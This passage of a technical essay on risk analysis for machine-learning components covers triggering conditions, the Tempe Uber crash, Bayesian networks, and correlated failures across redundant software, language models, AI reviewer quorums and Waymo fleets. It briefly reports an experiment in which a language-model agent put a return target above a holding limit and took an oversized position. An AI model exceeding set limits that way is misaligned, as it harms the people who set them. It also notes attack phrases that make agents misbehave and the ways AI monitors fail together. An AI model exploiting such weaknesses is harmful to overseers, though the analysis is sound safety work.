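Because a few missed camera frames are usually harmless, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes hazardous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time an obstacle goes undetected during the approach. It uses these patterns as events in a fault tree.

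They also sort conditions by their effect. An obstacle's colour can affect the camera image but not the severity of a crash. Road friction doesn't affect the image, but it can determine whether late braking ends in a collision. The presence of an obstacle affects both the image and the outcome. In a risk model, colour therefore belongs in the network's failure probability, and friction belongs on a later branch of the event tree.

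ISO/PAS 8800, a later guidance document on AI in road vehicles, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. According to Werling and colleagues, it shifts attention from the program code to the data and development tools. Developers can use it to build an AI component that meets a given error rate, but they have to derive that rate from the vehicle's risk target some other way.

### The crash in Tempe

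On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, reconstructed the final seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
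| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent, and a programmed one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the car starts to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB reported that the driving system was operating normally and had recorded no faults, so neither a random hardware failure nor a coding error explains the crash.

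The changing classification was a performance insufficiency. Its triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing. But the sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop, and several design decisions turned a confused label into a death:

- The software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
- Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving towards the car's lane.
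- The one-second delay was there to prevent needless emergency braking.
- Uber's system switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

All four were insufficiencies of specification, because the software did what its designers intended. At 40 mph the car covers about 21 metres during the 1.2-second delay, and it needs about 23 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². Full braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 10 mph.

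The operator made a human error by looking at a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's oversight of its operators. ISO 21448 would treat an inattentive driver as reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it covers only series-production vehicles, not test cars. In a risk model, poor oversight raises the operator's error probability, much as a poor rating for work processes does in SPAR-H, and is not a component failure.

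A fault tree whose only software event was "network misclassifies a pedestrian" would have left out most of what went wrong, so an analyst has to examine the rules that act on the network's output as carefully as the network itself.

### Turning a condition into a number

For each triggering condition, the analyst multiplies three quantities:

rate of hazardous events = (rate at which the condition occurs) × P(hazardous output, given the condition) × P(nothing catches it, given both)

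The last factor depends on the first two. Suppose low sun shines into the camera in one pedestrian encounter out of 50, and the network then misses one pedestrian in 200. The driver normally overlooks one such miss in ten, but the same sun dazzles the driver, who then overlooks half of them. The result is one uncaught miss in 20,000 encounters, whereas using the driver's normal rate would give one in 100,000.

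Werling and colleagues begin with the hazardous situation and leave the conditions until later. For a brief event, their formula is:

λ(injury) = λ(situation) × P(system fails to react) × P(collision) × P(injury)

The first factor is a rate per hour, and each probability is conditional on the factors before it. The description of the situation omits rain, because rain makes a missed obstacle more likely but doesn't change the consequences of missing it. Rain is accounted for in the probability that the system fails to react, which is an average over all the conditions in which the situation can occur. Leaving rain out of the description keeps the number of situations manageable.

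Sometimes the first factor is small enough to make the risk acceptable. Their example is a tree that falls between the car and the vehicle ahead in a motorway traffic jam. They estimate that this happens to a car about six times in a billion hours. Even if the system never reacts and one in ten of these collisions causes a severe injury, that is one severe injury in about 1.7 billion hours. They accept that risk without requiring the car to detect falling trees.

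A stationary vehicle that partly blocks the lane is far more common, at about once in 50 hours of driving. If the car does not react, it always hits the vehicle, and they assume that one collision in ten is fatal. To keep deaths in this situation to one in a billion hours, the system can fail to react at most once in two million encounters. Nobody can stage that many encounters on a test track, so their design compares three different types of sensor instead of relying on a single one.

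### Linking the conditions

Multiplying separate probabilities becomes unreliable when conditions influence one another. A Bayesian network handles this by storing, for each event, a probability for every combination of its direct causes. *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2023) describes one built at Bosch for a neural network that detects vehicles in lidar data. Two experts drew the links, and the researchers estimated the probabilities from recorded drives, mostly on motorways near Stuttgart. In this model, weather affects the state of the road and the light, which both affect reflections. The chance of a missed detection depends on reflections and on whether the object is partly hidden or partly out of view.

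A smaller network with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Rain falls 10% of the time. Strong reflections occur 40% of the time in rain and 5% of the time otherwise. The detector misses 2% of objects when there are strong reflections and 0.2% when there are none.

- In rain: 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.002 = 0.0092
- In dry weather: 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.0029
- Overall: 0.1 × 0.0092 + 0.9 × 0.0029 = 0.0035, or about one miss in 280

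This helps because each link can have its own evidence. Weather records show how often it rains, and only the last link needs tests of the detector. If the manufacturer wants to sell the car where it rains 30% of the time, the analyst changes one number and gets a miss probability of 0.0048, or about one in 210, with no new tests. This assumes that rain affects the detector only through reflections. If raindrops also scatter the laser light, the network needs another link.

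### Looking for conditions nobody listed

Experts can draw only the links they think of. ISO 21448 lists factors to start from, but *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) says the standard doesn't give a concrete method for finding new ones. Adee and colleagues used their Bayesian network to search for new factors.

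They learned the probabilities from 80% of the data and used the network to judge how unusual each result in the remaining 20% was. For example, missing an object in plain view would be unusual, but missing one behind a lorry would not. They flagged a scene if more than 5% of its objects had results among the rarest 5%. On average, this selected under 4% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to inspect.

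For missed detections, the experts looked at 62 flagged scenes and suggested a new condition in 33 of them. They most often suggested dense traffic and the dimensions of the vehicle, and more rarely cars loaded on a trailer. Eight of the suggestions were wrong labels in the test data rather than conditions on the road.

The researchers then added a suggested condition to the network and counted the flagged scenes again. Adding traffic density removed about a quarter of the flagged scenes, so they kept it. Adding whether the other vehicle was parked, stopped or moving increased the number of flagged scenes by 29%, so they rejected it. They couldn't decide whether driving in a city matters, because they had only 863 data points from cities, compared with 199,645 from motorways.

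The experts found no explanation in the other 29 scenes. Some of these were probably chance results, which are expected at a 5% threshold, but others may involve a condition that people don't notice. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may remain incomplete after many rounds.

An analyst can estimate an upper limit on how often unlisted conditions occur. If 30,000 randomly sampled encounters all fit conditions on the list, then by the 3/n rule at most about one encounter in 10,000 involves an unlisted condition, with 95% confidence. If the analyst also assumes that the network always fails in such cases, as Kläs and colleagues did for stop signs outside the tested conditions, unlisted conditions add up to about one in 10,000 to the failure probability. That is small compared with a target of one in 500, but it is 100 times a target of one in a million.

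The limit depends on people recognising an unfamiliar condition when they see one. ISO's examples of relevant factors include vibration at the sensor's mounting and the optical properties of the windscreen, neither of which would look unusual to someone watching the recording. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* makes a more general objection.

This 2023 paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems adopts the principle that a probability is measurable only if the range of possible outcomes is known, and recommends relying largely on qualitative judgement when it isn't. The 3/n limit avoids part of this objection because it requires only that someone can recognise an outcome as new, but it can't help with conditions that nobody would recognise.

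### How BMW measures the conditions

Werling and colleagues prefer the term "influence factor" to "triggering condition". A triggering condition is either present or absent, whereas speed, rain and viewing angle vary continuously, and so do their effects. Counting every late detection as a complete failure would also exaggerate the risk. A car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres from the obstacle, it hits it at about 30 km/h, which is much less dangerous than hitting it at 60 km/h.

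They use designed experiments to find out which factors matter. Their example concerns the distance at which a sensor detects the vehicle blocking the lane. They suspect four factors and pick a low and a high value for each: the blocking vehicle's offset, its angle, the approaching car's speed, and rain.

The team changes one factor at a time. It tests one setting with all four factors low and four settings that each have a different factor high, and repeats each test 20 times because detection distance varies by chance. In these 100 experiments, offset and speed appear to affect detection distance, while the vehicle's angle and rain do not appear to.

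A factorial design instead tests all 16 combinations of low and high values, with six repeats of each, for a total of 96 experiments. The analysis now shows that the angle matters too, and that its effect depends on speed.

The data are simulated, so the right answer is known. The rule behind them, with each factor coded as −1 for low and +1 for high, is:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + random noise

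Here x₁ is the offset, x₂ the angle and x₃ the speed. With the offset low, the average results in arbitrary units are:

| | Low speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle straight | −1 | 9 |
| Vehicle turned | −1 | 1 |

At low speed, the angle makes no difference. The one-at-a-time tests always kept speed low when they changed the angle, so repeating them could not have revealed the effect. The factorial design is also more precise, because every experiment provides information about every factor. For each factor, it compares 48 results at the high setting with 48 at the low setting, instead of 20 with 20, which makes its margins of error about a third narrower.

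The number of combinations doubles with each added factor, so ten factors would need 1,024 tests. Engineers usually test only a selected fraction, assuming that effects involving three or more factors at once are negligible. These tests could miss a hazard that needs three conditions together, such as a turned vehicle, high speed and low sun.

Once the team knows the factors, it builds a Bayesian network and simulates the situation many times. Each run draws a vehicle type, speed, angle and offset from fleet data, then a detection distance for each sensor, and calculates when the car brakes, how fast it hits the obstacle and how likely an injury is. In the example, 100,000 runs give 5.6 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 situations, or about 1.1 per million hours of driving. That is more than seven times the rate the example assumes for human drivers across all situations combined.

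The simulation also shows that most of the risk occurs at high speed and that better brake control would hardly help. The team's remedy is to limit how much faster the car can go than the traffic in the next lane, because a queue there makes vehicles stop between lanes. This change reduces the risk without altering a network, and a failure rate from road tests alone would not have suggested it.

This framework uses one safety design for both faults and performance limits, but simulates only the performance limits. BMW handles coding faults with the development rules of ISO 26262 and uses a separate fault tree for random hardware failures where the required integrity level is high enough. The simulated injury rate therefore leaves out ordinary software errors.

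### A separate category or an old one

A performance insufficiency fits the usual definition of a systematic failure, and ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults. It keeps the two separate because insufficiencies need different measures, such as searching for hazardous scenarios and restricting where the system operates.

Werling and colleagues argue that separate standards for faults and performance insufficiencies work for driver assistance, where a simple limit on steering force can deal with the dangerous faults and the driver can correct the remaining errors. When the driver isn't watching, the same perception software has to meet strict demands for both faults and performance, so having two standards duplicates work and may leave gaps in responsibility. They also point out that engineers outside the car industry already treat a sensor's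 limits as part of functional safety.

Others go further and propose a new type of failure. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, treat performance limitations as a different threat from faults, with lack of knowledge as the root cause. Hume (2024), in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, lists "uncertainty related failures" as a third type alongside random and systematic failures, but gives no source.

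The term probably comes from Germany. Hume also mentions "AI blueprints", a concept that Putzer and Wozniak developed in *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* for VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a set of rules from the German electrical engineering association VDE. Hume lists these rules among the relevant standards. They apply to all industries but have had limited force. The Johner Institute, which advises medical device makers, recommended them but thought auditors were unlikely to demand them.

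There is also a case for classing a network's errors as random. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that all machine-learning models are stochastic and therefore subject to random errors. This doesn't hold for a trained network that gives the same answer to the same image every time. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, make a more practical proposal to count the network's errors toward the rate of dangerous random failures that a safety integrity level allows. If the limit is one failure in 10 million hours and the network accounts for 90% of it, the hardware is allowed only one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

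Classifying a failure as a performance insufficiency rather than a software error doesn't change the arithmetic of a fault tree, but it affects what developers may leave unrepaired. ISO 26262 calls for correcting a known software error, while ISO 21448 allows a known performance insufficiency to remain if its measured contribution to the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable for a network that can't be perfect, but a company could misuse it by describing a correctable bug as a performance insufficiency.

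Treating the categories as separate events can also cause double counting. If engineers test the complete chain from camera to braking command, the misses they count include those caused by coding errors. An analyst who then adds a separate event for the same coding errors counts them twice. The separate event is right only if the test covered the network alone.

### Conditions for a language model

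ISO 21448 covers road vehicles that interpret their surroundings through sensors, so applying it to language models is an analogy, but its causal chain fits well. In Ling and colleagues' portfolio experiment, the insufficiency was a tendency to prioritize the return target over the holding limit, the triggering condition was a target that no permitted trade could reach, and the hazardous output was an oversized holding. A program that rejected trades exceeding the limit would have broken the chain.

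Factor screening may transfer even better, because agent runs are cheap. An engineer could vary eight factors, such as session length, the wording of the request and whether two readings disagree. A well-chosen set of 64 combinations is enough to estimate all eight effects and all 28 interactions between pairs, if larger interactions are negligible. That assumption is less safe for a language model than for a radar, because nobody knows whether a language model's behaviour depends on only a few factors at a time.

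Listing the triggering conditions is the harder problem. Car makers can start from weather, light and road layout, and fleets of cars record how often each condition occurs. Analysts of a general-purpose assistant have no such starting point. Checking for unlisted conditions also becomes meaningless, because the person sorting the requests can't tell which differences in wording affect the model. For an assistant that reads alarm lists in a fixed format from one control room, an analyst could still write a usable list of conditions and estimate their frequencies from the plant's logs.

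Some triggering conditions, unlike fog, are produced deliberately. An attacker who finds a phrase that makes an agent misbehave can use it on every demand, so its past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. For an agent that reads emails or web pages from strangers, the analyst should assume that a known attack phrase will occur on every demand and reduce the risk by other means, such as limiting what the agent can do.

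## Failures shared by copies and by related models

Copies of an agent share their weights, so a phrase that makes one copy misbehave will make the others misbehave too. Copies also share mistakes that nobody provokes. Models from different companies are less alike, but they still tend to fail on the same inputs. Multiplying their failure probabilities under an AND gate will therefore usually underestimate the probability that they all fail.

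### One design exposed a thousand times

Suppose 1,000 cars run the same network and each meets 3,000 pedestrians a year. The network always fails to detect a person in one unusual pose, which occurs once in a million encounters. A single car would make this error about once in 333 years, but the fleet would make it about three times a year.

A fleet of 1,000 different networks, each with its own blind spot of that size, would also miss about three people a year. Copying one network doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes them happen together. Suppose 200 cars are out in a storm that 1% of separately trained networks cannot handle. If the cars run 200 different networks, about two fail. If they run copies of one network, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that all 200 do. Two stalled cars are a nuisance, but 200 can block ambulances. A fault tree for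 one car cannot represent this, so the risk model for a fleet needs a separate accident sequence in which many cars fail at once.

Copies provide evidence quickly. The fleet meets three million pedestrians a year, and by the 3/n rule a year without a miss would support a failure probability of at most about one in a million for that version. But 200 encounters in one storm provide less evidence than 200 encounters on different days.

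### Why separately built versions fail together

N-version programming is an old way of using different designs instead of copies. Several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Its early supporters assumed that teams working separately would write programs that failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that is unlikely.

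Now let θ(x) be the share of all versions competent teams might write that would fail on input x. Two versions picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the operational profile, this probability equals the variance of θ plus the square of its mean, the same result as for two runs of one model.

If two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing would be the square of the mean, but the variance adds to it. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so otherwise two versions fail together more often than they would if they were independent. This happens even if the teams never talk to each other or copy each other's mistakes, as long as some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

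The size of the effect depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. In both columns below, a version fails on 1% of demands on average. In the right-hand column, all the failures occur on 2% of demands, and half of the versions fail on each of those.

| | Every input equally hard | 2% of inputs fail half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of θ | 0 | 0.0049 |
| Two versions fail together | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
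| Majority of three versions fails | about 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 100 |
| Majority of 21 versions fails | practically never | 1 in 100 |

In the right-hand column, each of the three versions is wrong on half of the hard inputs, independently of the others, so their majority is also wrong on half of them. Hard inputs make up 2% of all inputs, so the majority fails on 1% of inputs, the same rate as a single version. Adding 18 more versions leaves that rate unchanged.

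If 60% of versions failed on each hard input instead, a majority of three would fail on 65% of those inputs, so voting would be worse than using one version. If 40% failed, a majority of three would fail on 35%, and adding versions would keep helping. As the number of versions grows, the vote's failure probability approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of the population fails (plus half the share on which exactly half fails). *Odds Law* (2026) proves a similar limit for any committee whose members share a cause of error.

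Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they invented distributions that seemed reasonable. In one, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail, and the average failure probability is 2 in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a vote among five would have a failure probability below one in a billion. With the invented distribution, reaching that level takes 17 versions.

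Their formula describes versions picked at random from one population, and a particular pair may do better. If the two versions come from different populations, such as one trained on camera images and one on radar returns, the extra term is the covariance of the two difficulty functions. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that this covariance can be negative. If the camera network fails half the time on 2% of inputs, and the radar network fails half the time on a different 2%, they never fail together, whereas independent networks with the same failure rates sometimes would. This is the theoretical case for deliberately choosing diverse components.

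### Twenty-seven students and 48 coding agents

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) provided evidence from real programs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the answers against a trusted reference program.

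Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But more than one version failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the versions had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of the tests, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round. Others had overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Using students from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since every one in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. The student with the most experience of real-time programming also made several of the shared mistakes.

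Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed what they did. They had rejected independence only for this one program of a few hundred lines, and had not claimed that the method never works.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 made no mistakes in a million tests. Even so, two or more versions failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

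They also simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. This threefold improvement may not apply to every system that votes, because the median is zero in both cases and one very bad version, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the 387. Voting almost completely removes the effect of such an outlier.

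Voting does much less about a mistake that many versions share. The specification refers to the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. Eighteen versions failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and no group of three failed more than 419 times. At least two of those 18 versions appear in 31% of the groups. If all 18 fail on the same 419 or so tests, the wrong answer wins the vote in those groups. That would produce an average of about 131 failures per group (31% of 419), which is practically all the failures that remained after voting. Adding a few tests with long, thin triangles would have been an easier remedy than adding a third version.

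Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 contest problems in five programming languages. A single solution was fully correct 88% of the time, a vote of three 90% and a vote of five 91%. These gains from voting were 43% or 44% of what independent failures would have produced. When all the versions came from one model, the share was below 30%. Changing the programming language or the prompt made little difference compared with changing the model.

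Voting among versions from a single model still gave the higher absolute score, 94% with five versions, probably because more of the single-model groups came from the stronger models. A high score after voting is therefore not evidence that the voters are diverse.

### Models that give the same wrong answer

Language models answering questions show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on public benchmarks and found that pairs of models agreed substantially even when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection between them, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors.

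That last finding is compatible with newer models failing together less often than older ones. Suppose two models each err on 10% of questions and err together on 3%, and their successors each err on 2% and err together on 1%. The chance that the second model fails, given that the first has failed, rises from 30% to 50%, but the chance that both fail drops from 3% to 1%. The analyst should give the second model less credit as a backup, but the new pair is still safer than the old one.

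In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Running one model several times and switching models address different errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Variation between runs of one model was nearly independent (correlations between −0.01 and 0.03), so averaging several runs removes it. Each model's typical error on each question remained, and that error correlated between models at 0.64 to 0.67 on the measures least affected by extreme answers. Models of the same family had no more similar errors than other models. On one set of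 questions, combining 15 models would have reduced this error nearly fourfold if the models were independent, but the error didn't fall at all.

Errors in the answer key can cause part of such a correlation. If the key is wrong, all good models "fail" that question together, which looks exactly like a common cause failure. The same paper flagged 5.5% of its items as possible key errors, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. A safety test with few real failures could be much more sensitive to a wrong label, so somebody should check by hand every demand on which all the components failed.

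Researchers often summarise dependence as an effective number of voters, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. This is the same correction as for related test questions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models used as judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. As more judges are added, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also derives this ceiling. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 judges are worth about ten independent ones.

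This number is suitable for a discussion but not for a fault tree, because it measures how much the share of votes varies from question to question, not the probability that the vote is wrong. *Odds Law* points out that correlated voters still converge on the right answer if their shared influences never make most of them wrong. If those influences sometimes do, no number of voters helps. The more useful figure for the nine judges is the share of items that all of them got wrong, which was 5.1% of about 1,000 items. Independence predicts fewer than one such item. A system that required nine unanimous approvals would still have approved those cases.

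### Three sensors with almost no failures

The BMW framework contains a calculation that shows both the attraction of redundancy and its weak point. A car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, which gives the estimates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002 mentioned earlier. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss:

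P = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

The estimate is 1.1 failures in 100,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues note that testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so treating the sensors separately cuts the testing a hundredfold.

They state that this assumes the three sensors fail independently, which they consider plausible for a first analysis because the sensors work on different physical principles. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a condition that blinds all three, such as heavy spray from a lorry, the failure probability becomes about 0.00011, which is ten times higher and depends little on the sensors' individual failure rates. A test of 1,000 encounters would have only about a one in ten chance of including such a condition, so the results would most likely be the same as without it.

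To show that shared blindness adds no more than the original 1.1 in 100,000, the testers would need roughly 270,000 encounters without a joint failure. The hundredfold reduction in testing was therefore possible only because independence was assumed. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion about three voting programs.

Werling and colleagues give examples of weaker links between failures. Radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late braking and long stopping distances tend to occur together. The researchers' remedy is to represent each shared factor explicitly in the Bayesian network and to train the sensor channels on separate data.

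They also advise keeping a factor that affects several sensors, even if it looks too weak to matter for any one of them. Suppose each of two sensors misses one pedestrian in 1,000 on average, but 5.5 in 1,000 during the 10% of encounters with rain and 0.5 in 1,000 otherwise. Both sensors then miss the same pedestrian in 3.25 of every million encounters, compared with one in a million under independence. An engineer who screened the sensors one at a time might have dropped rain, because even in rain each detects more than 99% of pedestrians.

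### Several reviewers, one source of evidence

For language-model agents, the cause of a shared failure often lies outside the models. For example, a company may require three of five AI reviewers to approve before an agent deletes a database replica. If all five consult the same hour-old monitoring data, they may all approve for the same wrong reason.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, propose counting the fewest separate faults that could reach enough reviewers to carry the vote. If one stale feed reaches three of the five reviewers, the count is one, though the company might have expected three under a three-of-five rule. They prove that adding reviewers while keeping the threshold at three can never raise the count, since any faults that reached three reviewers before still reach them.

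The number of sources also depends on how far back someone traces the data. Two reviewers may query different services that read the same database. They then have two sources if the tracing stops at the services, but only one if it continues to the database.

As a hypothetical example, if each reviewer wrongly approves one request in 100, independently of the others, at least three of the five do so for about one request in 100,000. If the shared feed is stale for one request in 1,000 and the reviewers rely on it, bad approvals become about 100 times as common. Using five different models would not help, but giving the reviewers separate evidence, such as network traffic, service signals and the database's own log, would.

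He and Yu work at a company, and so far they have supported their work with theory and simulation but have not tested it on real models. Their count is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that any reviewer who sees bad data could be fooled, though a careful one might notice the old timestamp. The count still gives the analyst an easy first check that needs no failure data, only a diagram of where each reviewer gets its information.

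### When a fleet stops

This kind of shared dependence has already affected cars on the road. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. It said the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that a backlog formed.

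Each request for help was a sensible precaution for one car. The power cut was the common cause, and the shared component that failed was the queue for human attention. Suppose 300 cars each need a one-minute check every 100 minutes in ordinary traffic. Four employees can clear four requests a minute, so they can handle the three that arrive. During a power cut, each car needs a check every ten minutes. The same employees can then keep only about 40 cars moving, and about 260 end up waiting. An analyst who had measured the staff's response times on ordinary days would have given them nearly full credit as a safeguard.

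A fault in the software itself can also affect every car. In June 2024 Waymo recalled all 672 of its driverless cars after one of them hit a utility pole in an alley in Phoenix. According to the recall, the software had assigned the pole a low damage score, meaning that it rated a collision with it as unlikely to do much harm. One car had the crash, but the other 671 had the same flaw and simply hadn't yet met the same kind of pole in the same kind of place. (Whether a learned component produced the score makes no difference here.)

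### Measuring how far failures overlap

Engineers can measure dependence by running both components on the same demands and comparing the number of joint failures with the number that independence predicts. If two networks each fail on average once in 100 demands, independence predicts 0.2 joint failures in 2,000 demands, while the concentrated difficulty in the table above predicts ten. A modest test can therefore detect strong dependence. Showing that dependence is absent takes many more demands, because observing no joint failures in 2,000 demands only shows that they are rarer than about one in 670.

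It usually takes less work to collect failures of the main component first and then run the backup on only those inputs. Out of 100 such inputs, an independent backup with the same failure rate would fail on about one, and the backup in the table would fail on about 50. The fraction on which the backup fails is the conditional probability needed for an AND gate. The 100 failures should come from a random sample of real demands, because deliberately difficult inputs would exaggerate the overlap.

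Ghanem proposes a related ratio for pairs in which one model produces work and another checks it. The ratio is the checker's miss rate on the producer's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors planted from another source. Suppose the checker misses 10% of planted errors but 40% of the producer's. The ratio is then 4, and if the producer errs in 1% of its outputs, 0.4% of outputs contain an undetected error, instead of the 0.1% estimated from planted errors. Ghanem expects ratios above 1 when the producer and checker are closely related models, but calls this a hypothesis because nobody has measured it across writing, defending and attacking software together.

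The analyst also has to decide whether a shared failure means that the components are all wrong or that they all give the same wrong answer. If two networks give different wrong answers, comparing them exposes the error, and the system can stop if stopping is safe. If they give the same wrong answer, the error goes undetected and the system carries on. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a pedestrian is there, two wrong answers are always the same. Where there are many possible answers, engineers should count the two cases separately. The Colombian result of 87% suggests that wrong answers won't differ very often.

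Some methods try to correct for inputs that are hard for every model, to isolate what two particular models have in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, do this by estimating from other models how attractive each wrong answer is. The correction is useful for studying models, but a risk model needs the uncorrected rate at which the two fail together, because a pedestrian whom both networks miss is in the same danger whether the cause is shared training data or thick fog.

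### What diversity buys, and what copies buy

Buying a second model from another vendor helps a little, but Ghanem points out that it may still have the same gaps, because vendors train on much of the same public text and code. To find a better guide to diversity, Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared between their answers to open-ended questions. They then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, the overlap in wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models that write differently may therefore roughly halve the excess overlap, though the link was weak for individual pairs, and even the least similar pairs stayed above chance. Differences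 in what the answers meant, rather than how they were written, had practically no effect on the overlap.

Separate training data and different sensors reduce shared failures further, because they change which inputs are hard. A backup that involves no learning can reduce them further still. Ghanem argues that ordinary code analysers and mathematical proofs don't share a model's blind spots for the types of fault they cover, and the same goes for the mechanical relief valve on the boiler. But these backups catch only the faults they cover. A program that rejects trades above a holding limit won't catch a foolish trade that stays within the limit.

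How the system combines the components matters as much as how different they are. Suppose a good network misses 1% of pedestrians, a weaker one misses 5%, and the weaker one detects half of those the good one misses. If either network can trigger the brakes, the car misses 0.5% of pedestrians. If both have to agree, it misses 5.5%. The same weak backup halves the risk in one design and multiplies it by more than five in the other. (Letting either network brake also means accepting the false alarms of both.)

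However, one repair can fix every copy, which is a large advantage. In the earlier example, a fleet of 1,000 cars misses a person in an unusual pose three times a year. If engineers identify the cause after the first miss and update every car within a month, they can expect about 1.25 misses in total before the failure stops. If the cars had 1,000 different networks, each with its own blind spot, engineers would learn about only one car from each miss, and the fleet would keep missing about three people a year for as long as it drove.

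That advantage depends on somebody noticing the failure. Waymo could correct 672 cars because of one crash into a pole, which was hard to overlook. If every copy of a network misreads a gauge slightly in the same direction, there may be no crash to investigate, and comparing the copies will never reveal the error.

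## When the failure probability changes

Updating every copy of a network can remove a shared mistake, but it also replaces the component whose failure probability engineers measured. That probability can also go out of date while the weights stay the same, because the surrounding software or the demands change.

Engineers expect machines to wear out, programs to improve as developers repair their faults, and people to improve with practice and forget without it. A network with frozen weights does none of this by itself. Its failure probability changes only if somebody alters the component, which changes the difficulty function, or if the mix of demands shifts, which changes the operational profile.

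| Change | Closest familiar pattern | What differs for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Repair of a program | The repair can create errors on unrelated inputs |
| Fault in the software that runs the network | Fault in a program | Nothing: removing the fault restores the old probability |
| Worn sensor or new surroundings | Wear in a machine | The network has not aged, so reinstalling it does not help |
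| Notes that an agent stores | Learning and forgetting in a person | Each copy can learn something different, and deleting the notes undoes it |
| Deliberate attack | None | The opponent chooses the inputs |

### New versions

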